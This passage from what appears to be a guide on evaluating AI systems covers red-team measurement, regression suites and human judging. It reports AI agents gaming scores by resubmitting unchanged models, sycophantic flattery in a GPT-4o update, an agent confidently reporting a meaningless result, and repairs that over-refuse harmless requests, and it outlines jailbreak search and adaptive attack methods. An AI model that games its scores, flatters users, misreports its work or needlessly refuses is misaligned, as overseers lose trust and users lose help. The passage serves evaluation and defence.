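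Automatic detectors also make mistakes. The one Wei and colleagues built was 89% accurate. At that rate, it would misjudge 110 replies in a search of 1,000 prompts, more than twice the 47 weaknesses they confirmed. They therefore had experts check the findings, a sensible precaution for any search where real breaches are rare.

The team then has to remove duplicates, because an automated search that finds one working attack will soon produce dozens of variants. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) limit the similarity between attack texts to 0.7, where identical texts score 1, but they check only the average within each category, so some near-copies could pass. Two differently worded messages may also exploit the same missing check. It is therefore better to group breaches by cause, so that the shop counts two attacks as one weakness if a single repair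 to the refund agent stops both.

The report should also describe any other selection of attacks. Kumar and colleagues tried their attacks on a cautious baseline agent and replaced those that had no effect. This makes the set more useful for finding faults, but its success rates will be higher than those of attacks in general. Their privacy risk score of 65% for systems with several agents comes from attacks that had already had some effect on the baseline agent.

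### Harmless requests as a control

The easiest way to resist every attack is to refuse every request. A refund agent that refuses every refund would get a perfect score on a suite made up only of attacks.

The remedy is to pair each attack with a harmless request that resembles it. If the attacker is a customer pretending to be the shop's manager, the harmless request might come from an honest customer who mentions being a manager somewhere else and asks for an $80 refund on a broken kettle. The agent should refuse the attacker and refund the honest customer.

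Scale AI's *Fortress* does this for requests about weapons, terrorism and crime. It has 1,010 attack prompts written by experts, each with a harmless counterpart, and reports one score for risky answers and another for refusals of harmless requests. Its leaderboard ranks models by the risk score and puts the refusal score in brackets. Readers have to look at both scores, because a model that refused everything would still come first.

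There is no universally correct way to combine the two rates. Suppose version A of the refund agent falls for 8% of attacks and refuses 3% of the harmless requests that resemble them, while version B falls for 2% and refuses 20%. In a month with 10 attacks and 200 honest claims that look suspicious, B would on average allow 0.6 fewer breaches than A and turn away 34 more honest customers. The shop would probably prefer A if a breach costs $80, but it would prefer B if a breach could empty its bank account.

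### What the metrics count

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that cause a confirmed breach, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. In GreyZone's office-assistant run, one of the five messages in a single conversation led to the leak, which makes the rate 20% per message but 100% per conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) recommends publishing the rate for each family of attack strategies with every model release. Cisco sells AI security products, but the advice is good because an average over many weak attacks can hide one that nearly always works.

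A live search needs other measures. Discovery rate is the number of distinct confirmed weaknesses per hour, per query or per dollar. Coverage is the share of threat categories in which the search found at least one weakness. Novelty is the number of findings that differ from both the starting examples and published attacks.

The search by Wei and colleagues shows why any one of these measures alone isn't enough. A language model writes attacks in six categories, including reward hacking (satisfying the scoring rule without doing the task), misuse of tools and data exfiltration. A program then alters the prompts, keeps the more effective or more original variants and drops near-duplicates. With the same number of queries, this search found 47 weaknesses, compared with 23 for AdvPrompter (an earlier automated method), 18 for standard templates, 12 for three human experts and 5 for random prompts.

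The researchers also removed parts of the search to see what each contributed.

| Version of the search | Weaknesses found | Categories reached | Novel patterns | Found per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 47 | 6 of 6 | 12 | 4.7 |
| No diversity requirement | 39 | 4 of 6 | 6 | 3.9 |
| No coverage requirement | 44 | 2 of 6 | 10 | 4.4 |
| No limit on prompts | 52 | 6 of 6 | 13 | 1.1 |

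Without the coverage requirement, the search found almost as many weaknesses, but in only two categories, which the total alone would not show. The version without a limit found just five more weaknesses than the full search and, judging by its low efficiency, needed about 4,700 prompts instead of 1,000.

But coverage alone is a weak measure, because a single finding is enough to cover a category. The templates and AdvPrompter also covered all six. Oddly, these simpler methods did so with far fewer findings, while the reduced search covered only two categories, and Wei and colleagues don't explain why. Their main results also come from a single model, so the ranking of methods may not hold for other models.

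Breaches differ in seriousness as well. Wei and colleagues rate severity ($S$), breadth ($B$), novelty ($N$) and reproducibility ($R$) from 1 to 10 and combine them as

$$F = 0.4S + 0.2B + 0.2N + 0.2R.$$

They call a weakness "high-severity" when $F$ is at least 7. With $B$ and $R$ both at 7, a well-known weakness with $S=9$ and $N=1$ scores 6.6 and falls below the threshold, while a new one with $S=6$ and $N=10$ scores 7.2. Novelty interests researchers, but it doesn't make a breach more harmful, so a release team should leave it out of the severity score.

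The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by four AI companies, has drafted a rating that avoids this problem for attacks that get an AI model to help with hacking. The most important component is how much the attack lets someone do that existing tools don't, and this component limits the effect of the others, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*. The Forum advises against relying on the rating until it finishes collecting comments.

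### Measuring security by cost

FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, reports the cost of finding a working attack. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards* (2026), describes testing four leading models against combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Each model faced 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones. FAR.AI counted only "universal jailbreaks", prompts that got past the model's safeguards on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one risk area.

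Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, from which FAR.AI infers that finding one on either model would cost more than $14,200.

The difference between the two pairs of models is large and useful to know, but the release overstates what the test can show. It says the last two models "did not fail once", yet an attack that worked on half of the harmful requests would not have counted as a failure. The release also puts too much confidence in the figure of $14,200. If that is what the search cost, and finds occur at random at a steady average rate, the search would find nothing 5% of the time even if the average cost per find were only about $4,700. That is the 95% lower limit, and it is still 17 times the figure for Gemini.

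### What no breach in 300 attempts means

Suppose the shop's red team draws 300 attacks at random from a large collection, and none of them succeeds. As with 300 clean runs of a regression item, the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%, here the share of such attacks that succeed:

$$(1-0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

For many software features that would be an excellent result. But an attacker can try again. The pass@k formula, applied to the attacker, gives the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds at a rate of 1%:

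$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

Even if the system blocks all 300 test attacks, an attacker who tries 100 times could still have a 63% chance of getting in. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a success rate of about 0.05% per attempt, and showing that would take some 5,800 test attacks without a breach. It may be simpler for the shop to lock an account after five suspicious claims, provided that attackers can't easily open new accounts.

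Real attempts are rarely independent. If one attack in a collection of 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while an attacker who tries each one once is certain to succeed. An attacker who learns from the replies can also succeed more often than the formula predicts.

The same problem affects the 300 test attempts. If they were 30 attacks run ten times each, and repeated runs always gave the same result, the team would have only 30 independent results, and the upper limit would be 9.5%.

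The limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same collection. If that collection contains no attack that hides instructions in an attached receipt, 300 clean runs provide no evidence about that kind of attack. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML, 2026) advises using security benchmarks to compare models on specific tasks and never treating a score as a security rating.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

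Fixed tests tend to overstate robustness because developers choose their defences after seeing or guessing the kind of attack in the test, whereas real attackers adapt their attacks to the defences they see.

The ordinary prompts in AILuminate, the safety benchmark from MLCommons, come from two kinds of imagined user, one who asks for harmful content directly and one who knows a few simple tricks. Neither is an expert who adapts to the model's answers. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) write in *AILUMINATE* that such an expert would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses.

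Ghosh and colleagues also describe an exploratory study in which PRISM Eval, a testing company, let a program adapt its prompts to the model under attack. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system often did worse on another, so any fixed set of prompts is likely to be harder for some models than for others. They give no sample sizes for the study.

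MLCommons has since drafted a separate jailbreak benchmark, which measures a system's ordinary safety score, applies publicly known attacks and reports the difference. MLCommons found that all 39 models did worse under attack than in the ordinary test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds that several leading models had earned grades of "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use. Someone who adapted these public attacks to each model could probably do more damage.

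FAR.AI's results also show that an attack's success rate depends heavily on who builds it. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 231 of the 500 expert-guided ones. A fixed test made from the random combinations would have measured a success rate of about 2%, although experts reached 46% with the same public techniques.

The right experiment would take defences that had passed a fixed test, let attackers adapt to them, and compare the two success rates on the same systems. None of these studies does quite that, but their results all support the same conclusion, so a release team should treat a good score on a fixed set as a minimum requirement and also run a live search for attacks.

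### Publishing attacks or keeping them hidden

A published attack lets other researchers reproduce a result, check whether it was really a breach and build a defence. Developers can also train their models against it, and criminals can copy it. A hidden attack remains a useful test for longer, but outsiders have to take the result on trust, as with any private benchmark.

Mozilla's AI security team releases older attacks for free and sells access to newer ones. *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announces the free release of 185 attack probes, including six from Mozilla's bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for new attacks. Paying customers get access to nearly 500 that Mozilla has not yet disclosed. Withholding these is partly a way to make money, but it also gives defenders time to act before an attack becomes public.

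AILuminate divides its prompts at random. Each language has 12,000 practice prompts, which developers can use for testing, and 12,000 confidential prompts for the official grade. Each set has 1,000 prompts per hazard category. According to Ghosh and colleagues, only a tenth of the practice prompts are openly available and developers have to request the rest, although MLCommons calls them all public on its website. MLCommons also has a reserve of prompts that it can use to replace official ones and look for overfitting. This reserve supplied the prompts for AVERI's part of the double-blind pilot. The whole AILuminate family, including the jailbreak tests, now has 59,624 prompts and 477 images, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 109 models tested.

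Because the two sets come from the same pool, MLCommons could publish how much better each system does on the practice prompts. Ghosh and colleagues don't make this comparison in their paper, which reports no system results. The sets are large enough for the comparison. If a system gives unsafe answers to 1% of prompts, chance alone should make its scores on the two sets differ by less than about 0.25 points in 95% of comparisons, assuming the prompts are independent.

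Even a gap of zero would not prove that developers had avoided overfitting. MLCommons allowed its suppliers to write several variants of one prompt, so a random split can put variants of the same prompt in both the practice and official sets, as with the shop's rewritten complaints. Training on the practice set could therefore raise the official score too.

The official grade has other weaknesses. It counts only unsafe responses, so a chatbot that refused everything would earn the top grade, "Excellent". MLCommons forbids developers to tune their systems to refuse the benchmark's topics and can ban those who do, but harmless twins would detect excessive refusal directly. To earn "Excellent", a system must give unsafe answers to no more than 0.1% of prompts, which allows one in a category of 1,000. The automatic grader is designed to err towards calling answers unsafe, so a safe system could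 miss the top grade in that category because of two grading mistakes.

The lower grades depend on how a system compares with a reference made up of the two best-scoring small open models. As those models improve, a system's grade can fall even though its behaviour hasn't changed. The percentage of unsafe answers on the same prompts is a better measure for comparing two versions of one product.

The shop has less reason to publish its attacks, because few outsiders need to reproduce them and any thief could use them. It can publish the policy, what the attacker was allowed to do, the search budget and the number of breaches in each category. Its engineers will want to keep the successful attacks as permanent tests. The red team can keep the failed attacks private and replay them on later versions, since a change to the agent may let one through.

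## Discovered-failure suites: turning observed failures into tests

Red teams keep their successful attacks as tests, and engineers can do the same with failures that turn up in ordinary use. Goldsmith (2026), in *Evals Are Regression Tests for a Model That Moves*, suggests starting with the last twenty failures and saving each as an input with a check on the output. These tests can still miss a repeat of the same failure, because a saved case may fail only some of the time and a repair may fix only that case. Goldsmith is therefore too optimistic in claiming that the same failure can't reach customers twice without first failing a test.

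### From a complaint to a test

In the split claim from March, the shop's refund agent paid $400 on one order as five claims of $80. To turn this failure into a test, staff save the full record, including the conversation, the tool calls, the state of the database and the exact versions of the model and its instructions. They then replace the customer's name, address and order number with invented ones, using the same replacement everywhere a value appears, because otherwise one order may look like two. Finally, they rerun the cleaned case to check that it still fails, since one of the replaced details may have triggered the failure.

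The next step is to measure how often the agent fails. Suppose the March version overpays in 14 of 20 runs. The 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is then 46% to 88%. One successful run after a repair would be weak evidence that the repair worked, since the unrepaired agent also passes about 30% of the time.

The transcripts show that the agent compares each claim with the limit but never adds the claims up. The engineers can check this explanation by showing the agent the total it has already paid on the order. If it then overpays in only 1 of 20 runs, the missing total was probably the cause.

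The team should write down the correct behaviour before anyone repairs the agent. *Building eval sets*, an online guide for agent builders, recommends adding the test before fixing the bug, so that the test can confirm the fix. The guide also gives every test a list of things the agent must not do. For the split claim, the agent should pay at most $100 on the order, pass the rest to a staff member and explain why. It must not accuse the customer of fraud.

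How strict the check should be depends on who uses the reply. One of Goldsmith's sample tests requires exactly "72.00" and fails a reply that gives the price as 72.0 in a full sentence. This failure is real if another program reads the reply, but it is a false alarm if a customer does.

Finally, the engineers shorten the case by removing messages and rerunning it. They can cut a question about delivery and three of the five claims, since two claims of $80 already exceed the limit. A short case costs less to run and makes the fault easier to see. But length can be part of the problem. Jackson and Khan, of the Vector Institute, built an agent to analyse New York Airbnb listings and saw it lose track of earlier steps as its sequence of tool calls grew. If the refund agent overpays in 14 of 20 long conversations but only 3 of 20 short ones, the shop should keep the long version.

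### Showing the original and hiding its siblings

The engineers need to read the March case to repair the agent, and they may train the model on it. After that, a pass shows only that the repair handles this case. An agent instructed to refuse any second claim of $80 would pass too. A reviewer therefore writes similar cases and keeps them hidden until the repair is finished.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated system that starts from one observed failure and generates categories of prompts that might cause it again, each at most two changes away from an earlier category. Every category gets 20 harmful prompts and 20 harmless counterparts. A3 trains the model on most of the categories and sets aside about a tenth of them, chosen to be unlike the rest, for testing.

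The shop's reviewer can also change one or two things at a time. One sibling might spread the claims over several days, and another might replace the request for money with one for store credit. As in a red-team suite, the siblings need harmless counterparts, such as a case where a customer has broken kettles from five separate orders and the agent should pay in full.

If the repaired agent handles the delayed claims but not the store credit, the engineers know roughly how far the repair generalizes. If they need to read the store-credit item to make further progress, the reviewer releases it to them and writes a new one.

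Sibling prompts from a single source can be too alike. Zhang and colleagues used A3 to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, in a small open model. The repaired model failed on 5.3% of the prompts in the set-aside categories, but its sycophancy score on an independent benchmark fell only from 68% to 42%. The benchmark may be harder, but the set-aside tenth covered only about five or six categories, so 5.3% is a poor estimate of how often the model is sycophantic in general.

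### Failures that disappear on a second run

Suppose the shop runs its agent once on 1,000 prompts. The agent always fails on 50 of them. On each of the other 950 it fails about 5.3% of the time, which adds another 50 failures. The shop saves these 100 prompts as a suite, and an engineer reruns the suite without changing the agent. The agent fails the same 50 prompts again, but only about 3 of the others. That makes 53 failures, so 47% of the suite looks fixed.

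Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The shop picked some of the prompts because the agent was unlucky on them, and the agent passed most of those on the second run. But about 48 of the 900 prompts that passed the first time would fail on a second run, so rerunning all 1,000 would again produce about 100 failures.

One remedy is to add a prompt to the suite only after it has failed repeatedly. If the shop keeps just the 53 prompts that fail twice, about 50 will fail a third time, and only 5% will look fixed. But this rule discards nearly all the prompts that fail occasionally, which account for half the failures in this example.

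A better remedy is to run both the old and new versions again on the same prompts and ignore the run that found the failures. Suppose a repair fixes 20 of the 50 permanent failures and changes nothing else. The new version will fail on about 33 of the 100 prompts, so comparing it with the original run would give 67 fixes. The old version fails on 53 in a fresh run, which gives the correct difference of 20. Reviewers should do the same with siblings they kept because the old version failed on them.

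Occasional failures are best measured as a group. The shop would need about 850 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a repair had halved a 5.3% failure rate on a single prompt. With slightly more runs, it could test each version once on all 1,000 prompts.

### Why one model's failures are an unfair test of another

Building a suite from one model's failures also distorts comparisons with other models. Suppose agents A and B each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a suite made from A's failures, A fails on all 100 prompts and B on about 10. B looks ten times better, although the two are equally good. The shop will see this bias when it replaces the agent's model, because its suite consists of the old model's failures. The bias is smaller in practice, since models share many mistakes.

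The same problem affects adversarially collected datasets, which people build by looking for items that a particular model gets wrong. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a test of whether one sentence follows from another, annotators wrote items that a model would misjudge but another person would judge correctly. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that a new model can top such a test's leaderboard by making different mistakes instead of fewer. Selecting items this way can also leave out skills that the original model had mastered, so the test would not reveal that a new model lacks them.

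Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect with 18 language models. They used each model in turn to filter easy items out of four ordinary test sets. An item counted as easy if enough simple classifiers got it right using that model's internal representation of the text. They then compared all 18 models on the remaining items.

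Filtering with a stronger model made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on one of the full sets, but none scored above 45% after Phang and colleagues filtered it with the strongest model. The ranking also depended on which model was used as the filter. No model rose in rank on a set it was used to filter, and all but the weakest fell several places.

Some of the reshuffling is probably noise, because scores on the hardest sets were close together and not far above chance. But noise would not consistently lower models' scores on their own filtered sets. Adversarial NLI shows the same pattern. In its last two rounds, annotators tried to fool RoBERTa-Large, which then scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored at about chance.

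Filtering also favoured items on which human annotators disagreed. A suite built from complaints can also include disputed items, because a customer may report a correct refusal as a failure. The reviewer should check each complaint against the refund policy before turning it into a test.

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, a 2025 paper on testing models for bias, provides some evidence on the other side. The ranking of models hardly changed when the researchers varied how well a question had to elicit bias to be kept. This suggests that the exact threshold matters little, but it doesn't show what would happen if a different model had selected the questions.

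Filtering a test against one model also doesn't stop another from answering it without seeing the questions. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal multiple-choice questions that researchers filtered until Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer only 20.4% correctly from the options alone. GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, answered 51.5% correctly under the same condition.

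For a fair comparison, the shop should run A and B on all 1,000 prompts. If it can run only the failures, it can pool the prompts that either agent failed, which gives about 190 prompts, and each agent will fail on 100 of them. A third agent would still have an unfair advantage, because it would fail on only about 19. Bowman and Dahl suggest using an ordinary test set for regular comparisons and holding occasional contests to measure how hard it is to find failures in each system.

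### How closely a repair fits the test

Even for a single product, the value of a pass depends on how the engineers repaired the failure. Jackson and Khan divide repairs into "safer interventions" and a "danger zone", where a better score may reflect memorisation. The table orders their examples from general to specific and adds versions for the shop.

| Repair | Example in the shop | Jackson and Khan's category |
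|---|---|---|
| Switch to a stronger model | Replace the agent's language model | Safer |
| Change a general setting or add a critic | A second model reviews every refund before payment | Safer |
| Reword the prompt in general terms | "Follow the refund policy carefully" | Safer |
| Look for themes in the failed tests | "Keep a running total of refunds on each order" | Danger zone |
| Edit the prompt to fix one failed test | "Refuse a second $80 claim for a kettle" | Danger zone |
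| Copy failed tests into the prompt as examples | Paste in the March conversation with the correct reply | Danger zone |

When Jackson and Khan gave their Airbnb agent a stronger model and changed nothing else, its results improved on every evaluation. They say such a test carries no risk of contamination. That is roughly right for one planned upgrade, but a team that tries ten models and keeps the one that scores best is still overfitting to the suite.

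The table ranks repairs by how much a pass on the original test still proves, not by how good they are. The best repair for the split claim may be a few lines of code that make the refund tool reject any payment that would take an order's total refunds above $100. Writing that code in response to one failed test puts it in the danger zone, but it would work however the customer worded the claims. Engineers should read failures and fix their causes, and the hidden sibling tests can then show whether the repair generalises.

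Copying examples into the prompt may also generalise poorly. In the sycophancy test by Zhang and colleagues, a model with 20 examples in its prompt failed on 35% of the prompts in the set-aside categories, compared with 5.3% for the model A3 trained. The comparison is uneven because training can use many more examples than fit in a prompt.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) is a much larger study of whether repairs generalise. It used AI agents to repair ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, trained the model for about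 30 minutes at a time and received scores on several public benchmarks.

| Test | What the agents could see | How Chen and colleagues used it |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five scored benchmarks | Names, descriptions, starting scores, hints for improvement and new scores after each attempt, but no test examples | As the target for the agents |
| Three capability benchmarks | Whether the model passed | To reject methods that did serious damage |
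| One held-out benchmark | No name, examples or scores | To check generalisation and choose a method for the final tests |
| Petri, an automated audit | No scenarios, because an AI auditor invented them afterwards | As the final test |

Only the evaluator could read the held-out files, which belonged to a separate user account on the computer. The paper is inconsistent about whether the agents knew a held-out benchmark existed. According to the main text, their briefing never mentioned one, but the template in the appendix includes a note about it. This probably matters little, because the note didn't identify the benchmark.

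A more serious limitation is that the held-out benchmarks come from published work, so Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned about them in training, and the agents could search for them on the web. The rules forbade using benchmark data, and a second model checked the agents' code before each training run. Still, Petri's scenarios are the better test of generalisation because they were newly invented.

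The leading method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten behaviours. The methods chosen for the final tests also did better in almost all the Petri audits. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. Those percentages come from the benchmarks whose scores the agents were trying to improve, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of roughly 150 noisy results inflates the score.

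Scoring several benchmarks at once was important. When agents working on hidden instructions targeted only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks they had not targeted, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the other worse by 11.9%. Three similar runs on jailbreaks produced almost no average gain on other benchmarks. On two of the three target benchmarks, Chen and colleagues rejected many of the methods with the largest gains because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests. A shop that tests its repair only on the March claim could likewise miss that the repair fails on related cases or makes the model refuse too many harmless requests.

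Higher scores on the target benchmarks also didn't always mean better behaviour in the audits. Petri rates the worst behaviour in a conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, a method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For hidden instructions, the corresponding scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two behaviours, so it is unclear whether behaviour stops improving halfway up the ranking.

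Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten methods reported in the paper, by between 9.5 and 12.0 points for five of them, although Anthropic's summary says that the repairs didn't degrade capabilities. The methods still passed because the check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one drop could be chance, but all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. That estimate assumes the results are independent, and some of them share a starting model.

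A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of those, the agent had exploited noise by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score. One of these reruns reached the top three for its behaviour, but Chen and colleagues excluded it from the reported results.

In a separate experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Their best result on Petri was 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was the target of the repairs, so the 65% is not a score on an unseen test.

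All ten behaviours already had benchmarks, and without a benchmark, agents have no score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that where research is hard to check, automated work could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

### Failures that nobody reports

A team that writes tests only after incidents has a similar gap, because some failures look like successes. Someone asked Jackson and Khan's Airbnb agent whether average prices differed significantly between New York's boroughs. The statistical test required the number of listings in each borough, but the agent used 5, the number of boroughs. The code ran without errors, and the agent confidently reported the meaningless result. A user who didn't know the method would have had no reason to report a problem.

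Many teams don't look for such failures. Goldsmith cites a 2025 survey by LangChain, a maker of agent-building software, in which only 37% of more than 1,300 practitioners monitored live performance.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure that the company had discussed as a risk but had not tested for before release. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27 the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

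The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a small user trial. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because trial users liked it. None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not yet made their work part of the release process.

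OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model during training for thumbs-ups from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial looked good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight, broaden its automated tests, explain even small updates and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Early access alone might not have helped, because the users in the trial had liked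 the update. Letting testers' doubts block a release addresses the actual mistake more directly.

OpenAI had reason to test for sycophancy before any incident, because its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it. The shop can likewise write a test for each rule in its refund policy, whether or not the agent has ever broken it. It can also check randomly chosen refunds that nobody complained about. As with regression items, about 300 would usually be enough to reveal a 1% failure rate.

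The engineer's blog on tianpan.co recommends labelling each test by whether it guards against a known failure or looks for a new one, and reporting the share of each. It also suggests writing exploratory tests for whatever is about to change, such as the model or the prompt, and regularly checking whether old incident tests still apply to the product. With these labels, the shop could see whether almost all its tests came from past incidents. But the share of exploratory tests measures effort rather than coverage. For example, fifty new tests of honest kettle claims would raise the share without making an unknown failure much easier to find.

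## Human-judged suites: measuring what automatic grading misses

Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the sycophantic GPT-4o update was slightly off, although the automatic tests had shown no problems. A human-judged suite records such impressions in a form that a release team can count and check.

The shop needs a human-judged suite for cases like the bereaved customer who asks for a refund after the deadline. A program can check whether the agent paid the refund, but not whether the reply was kind without being cloying, or whether the customer could tell from it what to do next. A support manager may also refuse to send a reply that breaks no rule. People have to judge usefulness, taste, professional quality and acceptability in practice, because nobody knows how to write a program that recognises them reliably.

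A program should settle any question it can, because a judge who reads only the conversation could approve a reply that promises a refund the agent never paid.

### Code that passes its tests but would not be merged

Software offers good evidence of how much automatic grading can miss. In an open-source project, maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change, called a pull request (PR), into the official code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main analysis, the maintainers saw only changes that had passed the automatic tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected.

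METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers, who did not know which changes were human-written, accepted only 68% of these 47. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model whose changes were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, some broke other code and some did not fix the reported problem. METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails half the time. It was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers.

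The 68% figure is based on only 47 human changes, so its margin of error is about 13 points. At 55% or 81%, the average gap would be about 16 or 30 points, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain. The gap also ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one maintainer in the study, so we can't tell whether the project or that maintainer is strict.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. In a small check, the tests wrongly rejected valid work on 1 of 27 issues, but the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit found flawed tests in at least 16% of the suite, so the assumption may have made the maintainers look somewhat harsher than they were. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would revise the work after a review. METR therefore presents the gap as a warning against reading benchmark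 scores too literally and makes no claim about the limits of the models, which are all from 2024 and 2025.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller, earlier study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes, four of which had passed the tests, they judged none ready to merge. They estimated that those four needed an average of 26 more minutes of work, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for people to do the original tasks. That estimate is more informative than the judgment that none were ready, because a change that needs 26 minutes of repairs may still save time. The shop could likewise ask its judges how long they would spend editing a reply before sending it.

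Maintainer approval also has limits as a standard, and timing the software is a better way to find out whether a change made it faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which coding agents tried to speed up software. It found no association between including a test and getting merged, and most of the merged tests also passed on the old code, so they did not show that the change had worked.

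### Choosing judges and preparing the ratings

Who should judge depends on the claim. Bordes and colleagues distinguish experts, who are slow and expensive, from ordinary users, who cost less but may miss subtle errors. An experienced support worker can say whether the shop should have made an exception for the bereaved customer. Customers can say whether they understood the reply and how it made them feel, but most of them don't know the policy, so the shop shouldn't ask them about it.

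The rubric should describe things that a judge can point to. Judges are more likely to apply their own private standards to "Shows empathy" than to "Acknowledges the death and doesn't ask for details the shop doesn't need". Three judges can then rate the same 30 replies independently, compare their reasons and rewrite any wording they interpreted differently. They should test the new wording on different replies, because they already know each other's opinions of the first 30. The pilot ratings don't count toward the final score.

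Next, the team removes everything that identifies the system behind each output. Style is harder to disguise than file names. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study of professional work, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A team can check its blinding by asking the judges, after they have rated everything, to guess which system produced each output.

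The runner should also randomise the order in which judges read the two replies. Suppose judges choose the reply they read first 55% of the time when the two are equally good. If the new version always comes first, it will win 55% of comparisons even if it is no better. Showing each pair in one order to half the judges and in the other order to the rest cancels the effect.

At least some outputs need independent ratings from two or more judges. Otherwise, the team can't tell whether low scores come from a strict judge or bad replies. When two judges disagree, a third can decide without seeing their ratings. If the judges discuss a disagreement, the team should keep the original ratings, because the discussion may only show who argues best. If the judges read the rubric differently, the team must fix the wording and collect new ratings for every output it affects. But some disagreements are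 about taste, and for those the team should report that opinion was divided.

### How much agreement is enough

Suppose two judges each approve 70 of 100 replies and agree on 80 of them.

| | Second judge approves | Second judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First judge approves** | 60 | 10 |
| **First judge rejects** | 10 | 20 |

Agreement on 80% sounds high, but two people who approved 70% of replies at random would agree fairly often too. Both would approve 49% of the replies and both would reject 9%, which makes 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

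$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.80-0.58}{1-0.58}\approx 0.52.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With 100 replies, the 95% confidence interval around a kappa of 0.52 runs from about 0.34 to 0.71, so a small pilot can't show whether the judges meet a target such as 0.6.

Kappa depends heavily on how often judges approve. If each judge approves 90% of replies and they agree on 82%, kappa is 0, although the raw agreement has gone up. These judges agree only because they approve nearly everything, so they don't help find the bad replies. It is best to report the raw agreement, kappa and the table together.

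High agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right. Two people who both mistake long replies for careful ones will agree very well.

### Rubric scores or pairwise preference

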